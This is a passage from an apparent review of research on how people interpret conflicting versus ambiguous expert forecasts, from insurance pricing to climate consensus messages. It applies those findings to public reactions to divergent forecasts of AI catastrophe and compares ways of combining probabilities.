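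The scenarios also differed in tone. The conflicting firms were in "strong disagreement" and made their estimates "confidently", while the firms that gave the same range admitted that a precise estimate was difficult. An insurer might have given more weight to the 2% forecast because the firm behind it sounded sure.

A premium can also reflect a higher risk than the insurer believes there is. An insurer who thinks the true chance is 1.25% may still charge as if it were 2%, for the same reasons as the flood insurer above. If people respond to AI forecasts in the same way, conflicting figures could increase support for precautions without much changing people's estimates of the danger.

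### Best guesses

Smithson and colleagues measured beliefs more directly by asking participants in the art gallery experiment for their best estimate of how many of the 20 works were genuine. Here the worse forecast is the lower one. When the experts agreed on an exact number, 72% of estimates matched it. When they agreed on a range, 30% of estimates were at its midpoint and 30% at its lower end. When one expert gave the lower figure and the other the higher, 23% of estimates were at the midpoint and 34% matched the lower figure.

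People evidently become more pessimistic when they are uncertain. But Smithson and colleagues found no clear evidence that they were more pessimistic when forecasts conflicted than when forecasts were ambiguous. In a second experiment, participants estimated the number of sunny days from weather companies' forecasts. When a company had no clear forecast for some of the days, 40% of estimates were the lowest possible number, compared with 36% when the company's models disagreed about those days. This is a serious problem for the view, because estimates shifted a lot towards the worse end even without disagreement.

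Even the shift under ambiguity may depend on the task. Smithson reanalysed 8,665 responses from a study in 24 countries, in which people read sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports containing phrases such as "very likely" and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase conveyed. The midpoint between a person's lowest and highest figures was within five percentage points of their best estimate 75% of the time, more often than the figures produced by two rival formulas. These people were working out what an author meant, so unlike the head of a gallery who might hang forgeries, they had no reason to protect themselves against a bad outcome. People asked for the most likely probability of an AI catastrophe may therefore answer with the midpoint, while those asked how much to spend on preventing one may act on a higher figure.

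### Separate attitudes to conflict and imprecision

The formula with a single w can't represent somebody who reacts differently to disagreement and to vagueness. *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* (Gajdos and Vergnaud, working paper 2009, final version 2013) presents a model that can. Its example is a company that consults two climate experts before deciding whether to invest in a ski resort. One expert expects snow in a quarter of winters and the other in three quarters. If the company averages the forecasts or merges them into a range, it loses the information that the experts disagreed. Averaging gives a half, as though both had said a half, and merging gives "between a quarter and three quarters", as though both had given that range.

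In the model, the decision maker first evaluates her options on each expert's forecast separately. If an expert gives a range, she shrinks it towards its midpoint and uses the worse end of what remains. The amount of shrinking depends on her aversion to imprecision, θ (theta). At θ = 0 she uses the midpoint, and at θ = 1 the worst figure in the expert's range. She then combines the two evaluations, giving extra weight to the worse one. In the simplest case, with only two possible outcomes, that weight, w, is (1 + α)/2, where α (alpha) measures her aversion to conflict. A w of 0.7 therefore corresponds to an α of 0.4.

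Applied to the two messages about AI, the model gives:

- conflicting message: 15.5% + 14.5% × α
- ambiguous message: 15.5% + 14.5% × θ

Someone with an α of 0.4 and a θ of 0.2 would act on a probability of 21.3% if the experts conflicted and 18.4% if they shared the range. She shows conflict aversion because her α is larger than her θ. Gajdos and Vergnaud stress that these numbers describe behaviour, so 21.3% is the probability she acts on and not necessarily the one she believes.

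They derived the model from axioms, not from data. In *Conflict and Ambiguity*, Smithson (2013) tested an adapted version and four models of his own, which measured conflict and ambiguity by variance or distance. His 395 participants compared pairs of forecasts about global temperature or the Australian dollar, and also said which pair left them more uncertain. Sixty per cent chose two conflicting point forecasts over a shared range with the same end points, which supports treating conflict and ambiguity separately.

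None of the five models passed every test. For example, the version based on Gajdos and Vergnaud predicted that two identical wide ranges would leave people more uncertain than a wide range with a narrower one inside it, but 58% of participants judged the opposite. Smithson improved his models' fit by adding a penalty for differences in how vague the experts were. But he asked people how uncertain they felt, not what probability they would act on, so the Gajdos and Vergnaud version could fail his tests and still correctly describe the weight people give to the worse forecast.

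### Low probabilities and hazards without a record

Brain imaging supports separating α and θ but not the rest of the model. In *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, 32 people in a scanner chose between a sure $3 and guessing which type of card they would draw from a deck of 100, with $10 for a correct guess. The deck had three types of card, and they always knew how many there were of the first. For the other two, they received the exact numbers, only the combined total, or two contradictory counts.

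Participants made 32 choices in each condition. On average, they bet on the second or third type 5.4 times when they knew the numbers, 8.6 times under ambiguity and 4.4 times under conflict. The same people thus sought out ambiguity and avoided conflict. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex varied with the level of ambiguity, while activity in part of the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, varied with the level of conflict. How much a person disliked ambiguity did not reliably predict how much they disliked conflict.

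Gajdos and Vergnaud's model can't describe someone who likes ambiguity, because θ can't fall below zero. One likely reason for the result is that the chances of winning on the uncertain cards were low, between 3% and 47%. A few earlier studies found that people don't necessarily avoid ambiguity when the chance of winning is below about 35%. Another possibility is that ambiguous bets looked attractive next to conflicting ones. If low probabilities are the reason, people's attitudes to imprecision depend on how likely the outcome is, and no fixed θ can describe them.

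Most catastrophe probabilities are also low, but this doesn't show that people will welcome a vague forecast of disaster, because participants in the scanner stood to gain $10 and could not lose anything. The insurers faced losses at similarly low probabilities, and they charged more for ambiguity. When people face a possible loss, a range of 1% to 30% may therefore alarm them even if the experts agree on it, so disagreement would add less alarm.

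Insurers are also much better placed than people judging AI risk, because they have usually dealt with the forecasters before, can compare old forecasts with claims and can spread their losses over many customers. The two firms' forecasts in the experiment differed by a factor of four, whereas forecasts of 1% and 30% differ by a factor of 30. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) points out that precise estimates of low probabilities require large samples, which is a particular problem for novel risks. There is no sample at all for human extinction. Without a record, people might fall back on the worse forecast or ignore it as an outlier, and the insurance data don't show which is more likely.

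Forecasts of AI catastrophe often leave the date open too. Chesson and Viscusi (2003), in *Commonalities in time and ambiguity aversion for long-term risks*, found that many of the business owners and managers they studied disliked not knowing when an outcome would occur. These people also tended to dislike ambiguous probabilities of storm damage. The people most troubled by an imprecise forecast may therefore be troubled further by the lack of a date, even when the experts agree.

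### What the view predicts for AI

If this view is right, people who hear one expert say 1% and another say 30% will give an average estimate above the midpoint of 15.5%. Their average will also be higher than that of people who hear two experts both say "between 1% and 30%". The size of the effect is hard to predict from the insurance study, because the weight on the worse forecast (w) is 0.53 when calculated from the average premiums and 0.95 when calculated from the medians. The first gives an estimate of about 16%, and the second almost 29%.

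The view also predicts that conflicting forecasts will make people at least as willing to support precautions as a range the experts agree on would, even if people trust the experts less. If Viscusi's results apply here, the 30% forecast should have more effect when it comes second.

The formula becomes less plausible as the forecasts move further apart. For Yampolskiy's original 99% and LeCun's near zero, a w of 0.7 gives an estimate of about 69%. Few people are likely to hear those two forecasts and conclude that catastrophe is more likely than not. The weight w probably falls once the higher forecast seems extreme, in which case a forecast of 30% could frighten an audience more than one of 99%.

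## The view that people combine the forecasts and largely ignore the conflict

Someone who hears one expert say 1% and another say 30% may average the two, giving each forecast equal weight (w = 0.5 in the formula above), and conclude that the risk is about 15%. If she would also settle on 15% after hearing both experts say "between 1% and 30%", the disagreement has made no difference to her estimate.

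This view requires only that people treat two conflicting forecasts as if they were the two ends of a range. They can give either forecast more weight, so ignoring the conflict doesn't have to mean using the midpoint.

### Lotteries judged separately and side by side

The strongest evidence for this view comes from *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (Ohad Dan, Maya Sanghvi and Ifat Levy, 2025). Participants treated conflicting and ambiguous lotteries alike when choosing between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one. But when they had to choose between a conflicting lottery and an otherwise identical ambiguous one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one.

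*Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, an earlier poster on the same research by Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, reports an online study in which 240 people chose between a sure $5 and a lottery with a prize of up to $120. Two sources gave the chance of winning. In one ambiguous lottery, both gave a range of 25% to 75%, while in the matching conflicting lottery, one gave 25% and the other 75%. Other lotteries had a narrower spread (40% to 60%) or a wider one (10% to 90%), and people accepted fewer lotteries of both kinds as the spread widened. They accepted conflicting lotteries over the sure $5 slightly more often than ambiguous ones, but when choosing directly between the two kinds, they picked the conflicting lottery only 22% of the time.

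The reversal appeared within individuals as well as on average, as 82.7% of participants leaned towards conflict when the alternative was $5 and away from it when the alternative was ambiguity. Dan and colleagues suggest that people who see a conflicting lottery alone assume the truth lies somewhere between the two figures, so they treat the figures as a range rather than thinking one source must be wrong.

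The researchers also tested whether the way people distort probabilities could explain the aversion to conflict. According to prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles, a rise from 5% to 15% feels larger than a rise from 15% to 25%. When the chance of winning is low, people should therefore prefer ambiguity (a chance spread over the whole range from 5% to 25%) to conflict (an even mix of 5% and 25%). The distortion reverses near certainty, so people should prefer conflict there. But participants avoided conflict at both low and high chances. Anticipated regret didn't explain the aversion either.

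If these results carry over to AI, conflict aversion will rarely affect how people react to forecasts. A newspaper reader who sees forecasts of 1% and 30% has no second article, in which the same two experts agree on a range, to compare them with. The exceptions are people who choose between sources, such as an official deciding which of two panels to consult, and perhaps readers who compare AI with a subject on which experts agree.

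However, the separate judgments were not fully independent, because each participant saw both kinds of lottery on different trials and may have fallen into the habit of treating them the same way.

### Art experts and weather companies

Smithson and colleagues found a similar pattern with human experts in their art gallery experiment. Each of the 470 participants made 12 choices between pairs of experts to hire. For half of the choices, they read a summary of the experts' totals, such as 8 genuine works against 12, and for the other half they saw a table with each expert's verdict on every work. The percentages show how often participants chose the first pair of experts in each row.

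| Choice between experts | With a summary | With a verdict on every work |
|---|---|---|
| Known risk or ambiguity | 84% | 85% |
| Known risk or conflict | 82% | 82% |
| Ambiguity or conflict | 65% | 57% |

People chose conflicting experts over experts who agreed on an exact number 18% of the time, and chose ambiguous experts over them 16% of the time. If people disliked conflict more than ambiguity, the first figure should have been lower than the second. Yet when people chose directly between ambiguous and conflicting experts, they preferred the ambiguous ones by 65% to 35%.

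Suppose each type of information has a fixed attractiveness, and the odds of choosing one over another depend only on the ratio of their attractiveness. With summaries, the odds of choosing known risk were 5.1 to 1 over ambiguity and 4.5 to 1 over conflict. The odds of choosing ambiguity over conflict should then be 4.5 divided by 5.1, or 0.88 to 1, which means 47% of people would choose ambiguity. In fact, 65% did, so something about the direct comparison made conflict less attractive.

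The 65% to 35% split is the kind of result that supports the credibility view, but it could mislead anyone who applies it to the news, because it measures which experts people prefer when they can choose between them. The other two rows are closer to the situation of someone who hears about one set of experts and has to decide how much to rely on them. In those rows, disagreement did no more harm than shared vagueness.

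The preference for ambiguity also weakened, from 65% to 57%, when participants saw the individual verdicts. The table may have made the experts look more competent because it showed that they agreed about most of the works, which a summary of 8 against 12 leaves out. Similarly, a reader who sees only 1% and 30% can't tell whether the two experts agree on nearly everything except one assumption.

Smithson and colleagues' weather experiment supports the view less well. Its 556 participants imagined a business that depends on the weather and collected 12 forecasts from each of two companies. They preferred a company that always predicted sun or rain to one that sometimes had no clear forecast (ambiguity) by odds of 3.6 to 1, and to one whose models sometimes disagreed (conflict) by 6.7 to 1. This time conflict did worse than ambiguity even without a direct comparison between the two.

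The direct comparison still increased the gap. By the same calculation, participants should have preferred the ambiguous company to the conflicting one by about 1.8 to 1, but they preferred it by 4.4 to 1. After they learned what the weather had been, the odds rose to 6.5 to 1. They also tended to judge the ambiguous company more accurate, although the two companies had matching forecasts and outcomes.

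### Why separate judgments give different results

Conflict also did harm by itself in experiments other than the weather one. Zhu and colleagues showed each person only one kind of message, and those who read conflicting figures still trusted the bloggers less and had a weaker preference for what the bloggers described. Shou and colleagues likewise found that conflict made people less willing to take a COVID-19 treatment.

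One possible explanation is that Zhu and colleagues' participants had human sources they could distrust, while Dan and colleagues' participants saw only lotteries. The gamble scenario from the blogger experiment fits this idea. It also offered a money prize, $100, but the odds came from two named bloggers who said they had tried a similar gamble. Matching probabilities were 45% for the ambiguous gamble and 37% for the conflicting one, so a bet can lose appeal when the people describing it contradict each other.

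The other experiments don't fit so neatly.

| Experiment | Who or what disagreed | Did each person judge both kinds? | Was conflict worse when judged separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues, lotteries | Two sources | Yes | No |
| Smithson and colleagues, art | Two experts | Yes | No |
| Smithson and colleagues, weather | One company's models | No, except in the direct comparison | Yes |
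| Zhu and colleagues, first experiment | Two bloggers | No | Yes |
| *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, cards | Two counts of a deck | Yes | Yes |

Conflict did extra harm in the weather and card experiments but not in the art experiment, which is the opposite of what we would expect if human sources were the whole explanation. The weather companies may be a special case, since a company whose own models disagree can look incompetent in a way that two independent experts who disagree don't.

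The range of probabilities could explain the result of the card experiment. Every lottery that Dan and colleagues set against the sure $5 was centred on 50%, whereas the chances on the uncertain cards ran from 3% to 47%. *Neural Correlates* cites work by Baillon and Cabantous in which conflict aversion was particularly strong for low and high probabilities. If they are right, a result at 50% may not apply to a forecast of 1% or 30%. But Zhu and colleagues also centred their figures on 50% and found an effect, so the range of probabilities can't be the full explanation.

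The table is evidence against the idea that people mind conflict only when they can compare it with the alternative. Conflict did worse in both experiments where each person saw only one kind of message. People treated the two kinds equally in two experiments where they judged both many times. Both groups of experiments are small, and the reasons for the difference remain uncertain. For AI, the blogger experiment is probably the better guide, because catastrophe forecasts come from named people whom readers can distrust.

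### What people do with several forecasts

Attitudes to lotteries don't show what number people have in mind after hearing two forecasts. Psychologists who study advice have measured that number more directly, usually by asking for an estimate and seeing how it changes.

Audiences generally take uncertain forecasts seriously, which they must do before they can combine them. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event. Some advisers said that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, while others said that the Cubs had a 57% chance. For basketball, some gave a range for the total score, such as 197 to 217 points (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020).

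People thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure", but they did not mind the probabilities or the ranges. They rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice. When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one who had expressed uncertainty. As with the lotteries, the difference between formats was clearer in a direct choice than in separate ratings.

This also suggests another reason people prefer ambiguous experts to conflicting ones when choosing directly between them. Ambiguous experts give ranges and conflicting experts give exact figures, so some people may be choosing modest experts over ones who seem too precise. The effect is probably smaller for catastrophe probabilities than for basketball scores, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% has already admitted uncertainty about the outcome.

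Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, went on to test whether people act on such advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants earned money for accurate predictions. They made a prediction, saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser, and could then use that forecast or revise their own. For an American football game, the forecast might be 45 points in total, and half the participants also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In every study but one, people followed the forecast at least as often when it included a range, and some of the increases were statistically significant.

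In two of these studies, the researchers used a formula that would serve well as a measure of discounting:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first guess toward a forecast. If a fan first guesses 40 points, reads a forecast of 50 and changes her guess to 46, she has moved 6 points out of a possible 10, so the weight is 0.6. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the forecast and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Gaertig and Simmons gave people one forecast at a time, so their results support giving ranges for forecasts such as AI timelines, but can't show whether the weight falls when two forecasters disagree.

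People usually average numerical forecasts when they have two or more. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, confirmed this in eight studies with 7,334 participants. They also found that when two advisers both call an event "likely", people tend to conclude that it is very likely, as though each adviser had added evidence, whereas when both say 60%, people tend to conclude 60%. This happened for hypothetical and real events, and whether the forecasts arrived together or one after the other.

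The same thing happens in reverse at low probabilities, where most catastrophe forecasts lie. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) reports that two forecasts of 30% to 39% left listeners' estimates in that range, but two forecasts of "rather unlikely" moved them towards "quite unlikely". If several AI experts call a catastrophe unlikely, readers may therefore conclude that it is less likely than any of the experts believes, though giving the forecasts as numbers would mostly prevent this.

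Strueder and Windschitl (2024) suggest in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* that people may average numbers partly because it's the obvious thing to do with them. They point out that someone who senses that two estimates give separate information still has no familiar method for combining them. They asked participants to predict the results of tennis doubles matches using advice from two scouts. In some matches each scout had watched a different player, and in others both had watched the same two players.

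Participants moved further towards certainty when the scouts had separate evidence. This is sensible, because a second forecast adds more when it is based on new evidence. Verbal forecasts also had a larger effect than numerical ones. When both scouts gave the same forecast, estimates became more extreme by an average of 0.45 points on a nine-point scale if the forecast was verbal and 0.15 points if it was numerical.

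In a second study the scouts disagreed only slightly, with typical forecasts of 20% and 30%, or 70% and 80%. A person willing to average two forecasts ten points apart might still reject one of two forecasts as far apart as 1% and 30%, because they seem incompatible.

There is some evidence that people keep averaging when advisers clearly disagree. Budescu and Yu (2006), in *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?*, gave participants probability forecasts from two or three advisers and had them make many decisions. They compared the participants' answers with a simple average and with a version of Bayes' rule that treats the advisers as independent. A simple average predicted the answers well when the advisers disagreed, but the answers moved closer to Bayes' rule when the advisers gave extreme forecasts that were highly consistent with each other.

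People may not all average the forecasts. In the art gallery experiment, when the experts disagreed, more best estimates matched the worse figure than the midpoint. Averaging might better describe people who process one set of forecasts after another than people who hear a single alarming disagreement.

### Why the average can hide discounting

Budescu and Yu also found that disagreement made participants less confident in their answers. In *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (2007), agreement between advisers was one of the best predictors of participants' confidence, along with how predictable the event seemed and how confident the advisers said they were.

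People's confidence in their combined estimate matters because it predicts whether they will accept what the estimate implies. Two people may both put the risk from AI at 15%, but the one who heard experts disagree may be less willing to act on that estimate or quicker to abandon it when the next article appears. Researchers who asked only for a probability would miss this difference and conclude that people had ignored the conflict. So "ignore" may be too strong a word, even for people who average the forecasts perfectly.

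Budescu and Yu's experiments don't show how much of this loss of confidence comes from the disagreement itself, since a range the experts agreed on should also leave people unsure. But Zhu and colleagues' participants felt less certain about the medicine under conflict than under ambiguity, which suggests that a wide spread of figures isn't the only cause.

The lower confidence may also be a mistake. Yaniv (2012) explains the benefit of averaging by treating each estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Random errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so an average of several estimates tends to be more accurate than a single one. Averaging is useful because advisers make independent errors, and advisers who do so will often disagree. Yet according to Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, people underrate independent opinions that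 seem to conflict and overrate agreement between people who drew on the same information.

Many AI experts have read the same arguments and talk to the same colleagues, so five of them who all say 10% may provide little more evidence than one. An audience could easily give their agreement too much weight. Strueder and Windschitl's participants did take shared evidence into account, but the experiment made it obvious what each scout had watched, whereas journalists rarely explain where an expert's forecast comes from.

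### What 1% and 30% come to

People can combine forecasts in more than one way, and the method makes a large difference to the result when the forecasts are far apart. The simplest method is to take the mean, which for 1% and 30% is 15.5%. Statisticians call a weighted mean of probabilities linear pooling, and Hill (2023), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, describes it as "doubtless the most popular proposal" in several fields.

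Listeners have good reason to average the two forecasts. If they think only one expert is right, and that each is equally likely to be, the overall probability is half of 1% plus half of 30%, or 15.5%. They also get 15.5% if they think every value between 1% and 30% is equally likely to be the true one.

The geometric mean of odds gives a much lower answer. It takes three steps:

1. Convert the probabilities to odds. 1% is 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and 30% is 30 to 70, or 0.4286.
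2. Multiply the odds and take the square root. The product is 0.00433 and its square root is 0.0658.
3. Convert back to a probability. 0.0658 ÷ 1.0658 is 0.062, or 6.2%.

This method treats differences between forecasts as ratios. The combined odds of 0.0658 are about 6.5 times the lower expert's odds, and the higher expert's odds are about 6.5 times the combined odds, so the answer is halfway between the two forecasts when measured by ratio. The mean is halfway in percentage points, so it is about half the higher forecast and more than 15 times the lower one.

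Bayes' rule can produce an answer outside the range. If the two experts started from the same probability and then each saw independent evidence, the combined odds are:

odds from expert A × odds from expert B ÷ starting odds

The answer is 3.75% if the starting probability is 10%, and 0.4% if it is 50%. The second answer is lower than either forecast because both experts found evidence that the risk was below 50%, and the rule counts both findings. If the starting probability is 1%, expert A learned nothing from her evidence, and the answer is the other expert's forecast of 30%. AI experts share much of their evidence, so this rule would count the same arguments twice.

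The methods also respond differently to a more sceptical expert. Here is what happens if the lower forecast falls from 1% to 0.1%.

| Method | 1% and 30% | 0.1% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Bayes' rule, starting from 10% | 3.75% | 0.4% |

The mean hardly changes, so a sceptic can lower their forecast tenfold with little effect on people who average the forecasts. The geometric mean, however, falls by two thirds. It is so sensitive to very low forecasts that a single forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero. Anyone using it to combine Yampolskiy's forecast with LeCun's would first have to choose a number for LeCun's "effectively zero".

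A journalist could therefore report the same two forecasts as a risk of about one in six, using the mean, or one in sixteen, using the geometric mean of odds. Readers would not learn from either headline that the experts disagreed. A government that had decided to act on any risk above 10% would act only if it used the mean.

With more experts, the median is another option, but it can be the least stable one when the experts split into two camps. Suppose five experts say 1% and four say 30%. The median is 1%, the mean is 13.9% and the geometric mean of odds gives 5.1%. If one expert moves from 1% to 30%, the mean rises to 17.1% and the geometric mean to 7.5%, but the median jumps to 30%.

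## The view that disagreement lets people keep their opinion, and the climate evidence

On this view, disagreement mainly lets people choose whom to believe, and it need not lower their trust in experts generally or make them more afraid. Someone who hears forecasts of 1% and 30% can remember the 1% if they already think fears about AI are overblown, or the 30% if they are already frightened. Either way, they can cite an expert, so they have little reason to change their mind.

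An average would hide this reaction. Suppose half of an audience believes the risk is 10% and the other half believes it is 20%. Everyone then hears the two forecasts, 1% and 30%, and gives a weight of 0.8 to the expert closer to their own view and 0.2 to the other. The first group's estimate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%, and the second group's becomes 24.2%. The average rises from 15% to 15.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that people had split the difference. But the gap between the groups has grown from 10 percentage points to 17.4.

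A test of this view has to measure people's opinions before they see the forecasts. It also needs a comparison group that sees experts give the same wide range, because people can read a shared range selectively too. Disagreement might make selective reading easier, since a reader who favors 1% can point to an expert who endorsed that figure instead of picking the low end of "between 1% and 30%". The view also explains little about people who have no opinion on AI to keep.

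In motivated reasoning, the wish to reach a conclusion affects how people judge the evidence. But favouring the expert you already agree with isn't always motivated. If you have good grounds for thinking the risk is low, you also have some reason to think the expert who says 1% is more competent. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, make a similar criticism of the evidence for politically motivated reasoning. Supporters of different parties also have different prior beliefs about the world, so what looks like party loyalty may be reliance on those beliefs. Either kind of reasoning could polarise an audience, but people relying on prior beliefs should be easier to persuade with new evidence.

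### Reading uncertainty to suit one's views

Some evidence that disagreement polarises people comes from research on vaccines. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Nan and Daily in which people read blogs with mixed messages about a vaccine. Afterwards, people who had supported vaccines thought the vaccine was more effective, and those who had opposed them thought it was less effective.

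People also read a single range to suit their views. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) studied how people imagine the probabilities inside a range, such as one around the predicted rise in average global temperature. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people who accepted climate change tended to think the middle or higher values were the most likely, while more doubtful people tended to think that all the values were equally likely or that the lower ones were more likely.

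The effect remained when Dieckmann and colleagues controlled for numeracy and fluid intelligence, so misunderstanding the numbers doesn't fully explain it. Replacing conflicting AI forecasts with a shared range may therefore not avoid polarisation, because an optimist can read "between 1% and 30%" as about 5% and a pessimist can read it as about 25%. The effect weakened when Dieckmann and colleagues made the correct interpretation clear, but that is harder to do for AI because nobody knows how likely each value in the range is.

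Other experiments found no polarisation. Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave Americans a statement from a scientific institute, either on its own or with an explanation of why the evidence was uncertain. In one experiment, 601 people read about whether COVID-19 vaccines are linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. In the other, another 1,001 people read about whether hurricanes had become more frequent since 1900. Some participants in each experiment read that the link or increase existed, and others read that it did not.

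When the institute expressed no uncertainty, people who already agreed with it trusted it much more than people who didn't. Expressing uncertainty raised trust among people who disagreed with the statement and lowered it among people who agreed. In the hurricane experiment, prior beliefs no longer predicted trust once the institute expressed uncertainty. Beliefs also tended to move slightly in the direction of the uncertainty. For example, people convinced that extreme weather had increased became less sure about hurricanes when the institute admitted doubt about an increase, although they trusted that message less.

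British research supports the same conclusion. According to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, people's attitudes to global warming and immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about figures on those subjects.

However, in the hurricane and vaccine experiments a single institute admitted doubt, so readers had no rival expert to turn to. The blogs presented opposing sides, and their readers' opinions moved further apart. This fits the view that disagreement lets people keep their opinion, but the studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

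### Two forecasts of a rising sea

In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, Benjamin and Budescu (2018) studied the closest climate equivalent of the conflicting and ambiguous AI messages. They asked 130 students at two New York universities how far the sea would rise around southern California's ports over 50 years. Each student saw three pairs of forecasts, in random order, from two scientists identified only by generic labels.

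| Pair of forecasts | One scientist says | The other says |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 10 inches | 40 inches |
| Imprecise | 10–40 inches | 10–40 inches |
| Mixed | 10–25 inches | 25–40 inches |

After each pair, the students gave their best guess and a range of likely values, and recommended a figure for the port authority to plan for. They also bet $10 that their guess was within 10% of a simulated "true" value, and could bid for insurance against losing. A high bid suggested that a student doubted their own guess.

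The students' best guesses did not differ significantly between the three pairs, which supports the view that people combine forecasts and largely ignore the conflict. But they were least confident under conflict and most confident under imprecision, and their insurance bids showed the same pattern. Under imprecision, 12% effectively refused insurance, compared with 6% under conflict, and 5% bid close to the maximum, compared with 9% under conflict. The students also rated all three pairs on eight qualities. The conflicting pair scored worst on seven, including credibility and likely accuracy, and the imprecise pair scored best on those seven. The pairs did not differ on the eighth, precision, even though only the conflicting scientists had given exact figures.

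The students gave those ratings side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences, as it did with Dan and colleagues' lotteries. Their confidence and bids are better evidence, because those results stayed the same when Benjamin and Budescu looked only at the first pair each student saw. So conflict seems to have made people less sure of their answers even when they had nothing to compare it with, but this check included only about 43 students for each kind of pair.

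Students did not recommend higher figures to the port authority when the forecasts conflicted than when they were imprecise. This counts against the view that disagreement moves people towards the worse forecast. If it had that effect, an adviser who heard forecasts of 10 inches and 40 inches might cautiously tell the port to prepare for 35.

A second experiment, with 937 people online, found a stronger effect in the same direction. Participants' best guesses were below the average of the two scientists' forecasts, and further below it when the scientists conflicted. They were leaning towards the less alarming forecast, whereas the actuaries and insurers Cabantous studied had charged more under uncertainty. Benjamin and Budescu suggest that people may suspect the scientist with the higher figure of alarmism, or may simply believe that extreme outcomes are less likely. Insurers also lose money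 if they underestimate a risk, while these participants were betting on accuracy and lost as much by guessing too high as too low.

If people react to AI forecasts in the same way, those who hear one expert say 1% and another say 30% will discount the risk. Their own estimate will be below the 15.5% midpoint, and lower than if the experts had agreed on a range.

The experiments don't support the view that people keep the opinion they already had. Benjamin and Budescu asked participants about their politics and their belief in climate change, and neither affected their responses. The second sample was 32% Democrats and 28% Republicans, enough of both for a large difference to show. But the design gave participants little reason to take sides. They could win money for accuracy and knew nothing about the scientists' politics. Both forecasts also predicted that the sea would rise, so someone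 who doubts climate change altogether had no expert to choose. AI forecasts, by contrast, come from people with names and reputations, some of whom dismiss the danger entirely.

The second experiment also tested 30 mixtures of conflict and imprecision. Participants rated the two scientists' ranges about as favourably as a single shared range when they overlapped or one lay inside the other. They rated ranges that only touched, or had a gap between them, about as badly as two conflicting figures. Hinton's range lies inside Amodei's, so on this evidence the two should lose little by appearing together, even if people notice the difference, as Smithson's participants did.

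Participants paid almost no attention to where the disagreement came from. In the first experiment, some students learned that the scientists had used the same climate model and others learned that they had used different ones, but this affected none of their answers. So telling newspaper readers that two AI experts "used different methods" may not change their reactions much.

### A few dissenting scientists

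In the sea level experiments, both scientists accepted that there was a problem. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, studied what happens when a minority of scientists does not. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, they varied how divided scientists appeared to be. Even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. The effect did not depend on people's socioeconomic characteristics.

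Average support fell, which doesn't fit the idea that disagreement only polarises. If people had merely picked the scientists they liked, support would have fallen among some and risen or stayed the same among others, and the average would have changed little. Some of the fall may be reasonable, however, because the dissent is itself evidence, as in many of the experiments that Gustafson and Rice reviewed.

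Support was highest when people heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes very high agreement among scientists by default, and that a stronger consensus will not increase support unless almost no sceptics speak out.

But in other studies, people who were asked directly how many climate scientists agree gave much lower figures than this implies. In a 2013 experiment by Lewandowsky, Gignac and Vaughan, the average estimate was 67% among people who had not been told the true figure. In a later American survey, described below, the average was 78%, and only 12% of respondents put the figure at 95% or more. People may not think about dissent until someone brings it up. In that case, a report that doesn't mention scientists' opinions would produce more support than one that says 90% agree, even if readers would have guessed less than 90%.

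*The potential power of experience in communications of expert consensus levels* (Harris, Sildmäe and colleagues, 2018) offers a reason why a small minority might have such a large effect. People choosing between gambles act as though they give too much weight to small probabilities described to them. Readers told that "97% of scientists agree" may likewise give too much weight to the 3% who don't. When people learn probabilities by observing outcomes, the bias usually reverses. As an alternative to stating the percentage, the researchers therefore showed participants ten sets of ten silhouettes, in which each silhouette stood for an expert who agreed or disagreed. This produced some of the expected benefit in one of two experiments.

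### The gateway belief model and its critics

A consensus message tells people how many experts agree on a claim. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Lewandowsky and his co-authors told participants that 97 out of 100 climate experts agreed that burning fossil fuels was causing global warming. Harris and colleagues report that participants' estimates of the consensus rose from 67% to 88%, and that participants also believed more strongly that human emissions were changing the climate.

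The gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz, Feinberg and Maibach proposed in 2015, describes how such a message might affect policy. Rode and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning: most people don't examine the evidence for climate change themselves, so they use agreement among scientists as a sign of how strong it is. The effect should then pass through several steps:

1. The message raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree.
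2. The higher estimate strengthens their belief that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it, and makes them more worried.
3. The belief and worry increase their support for action.

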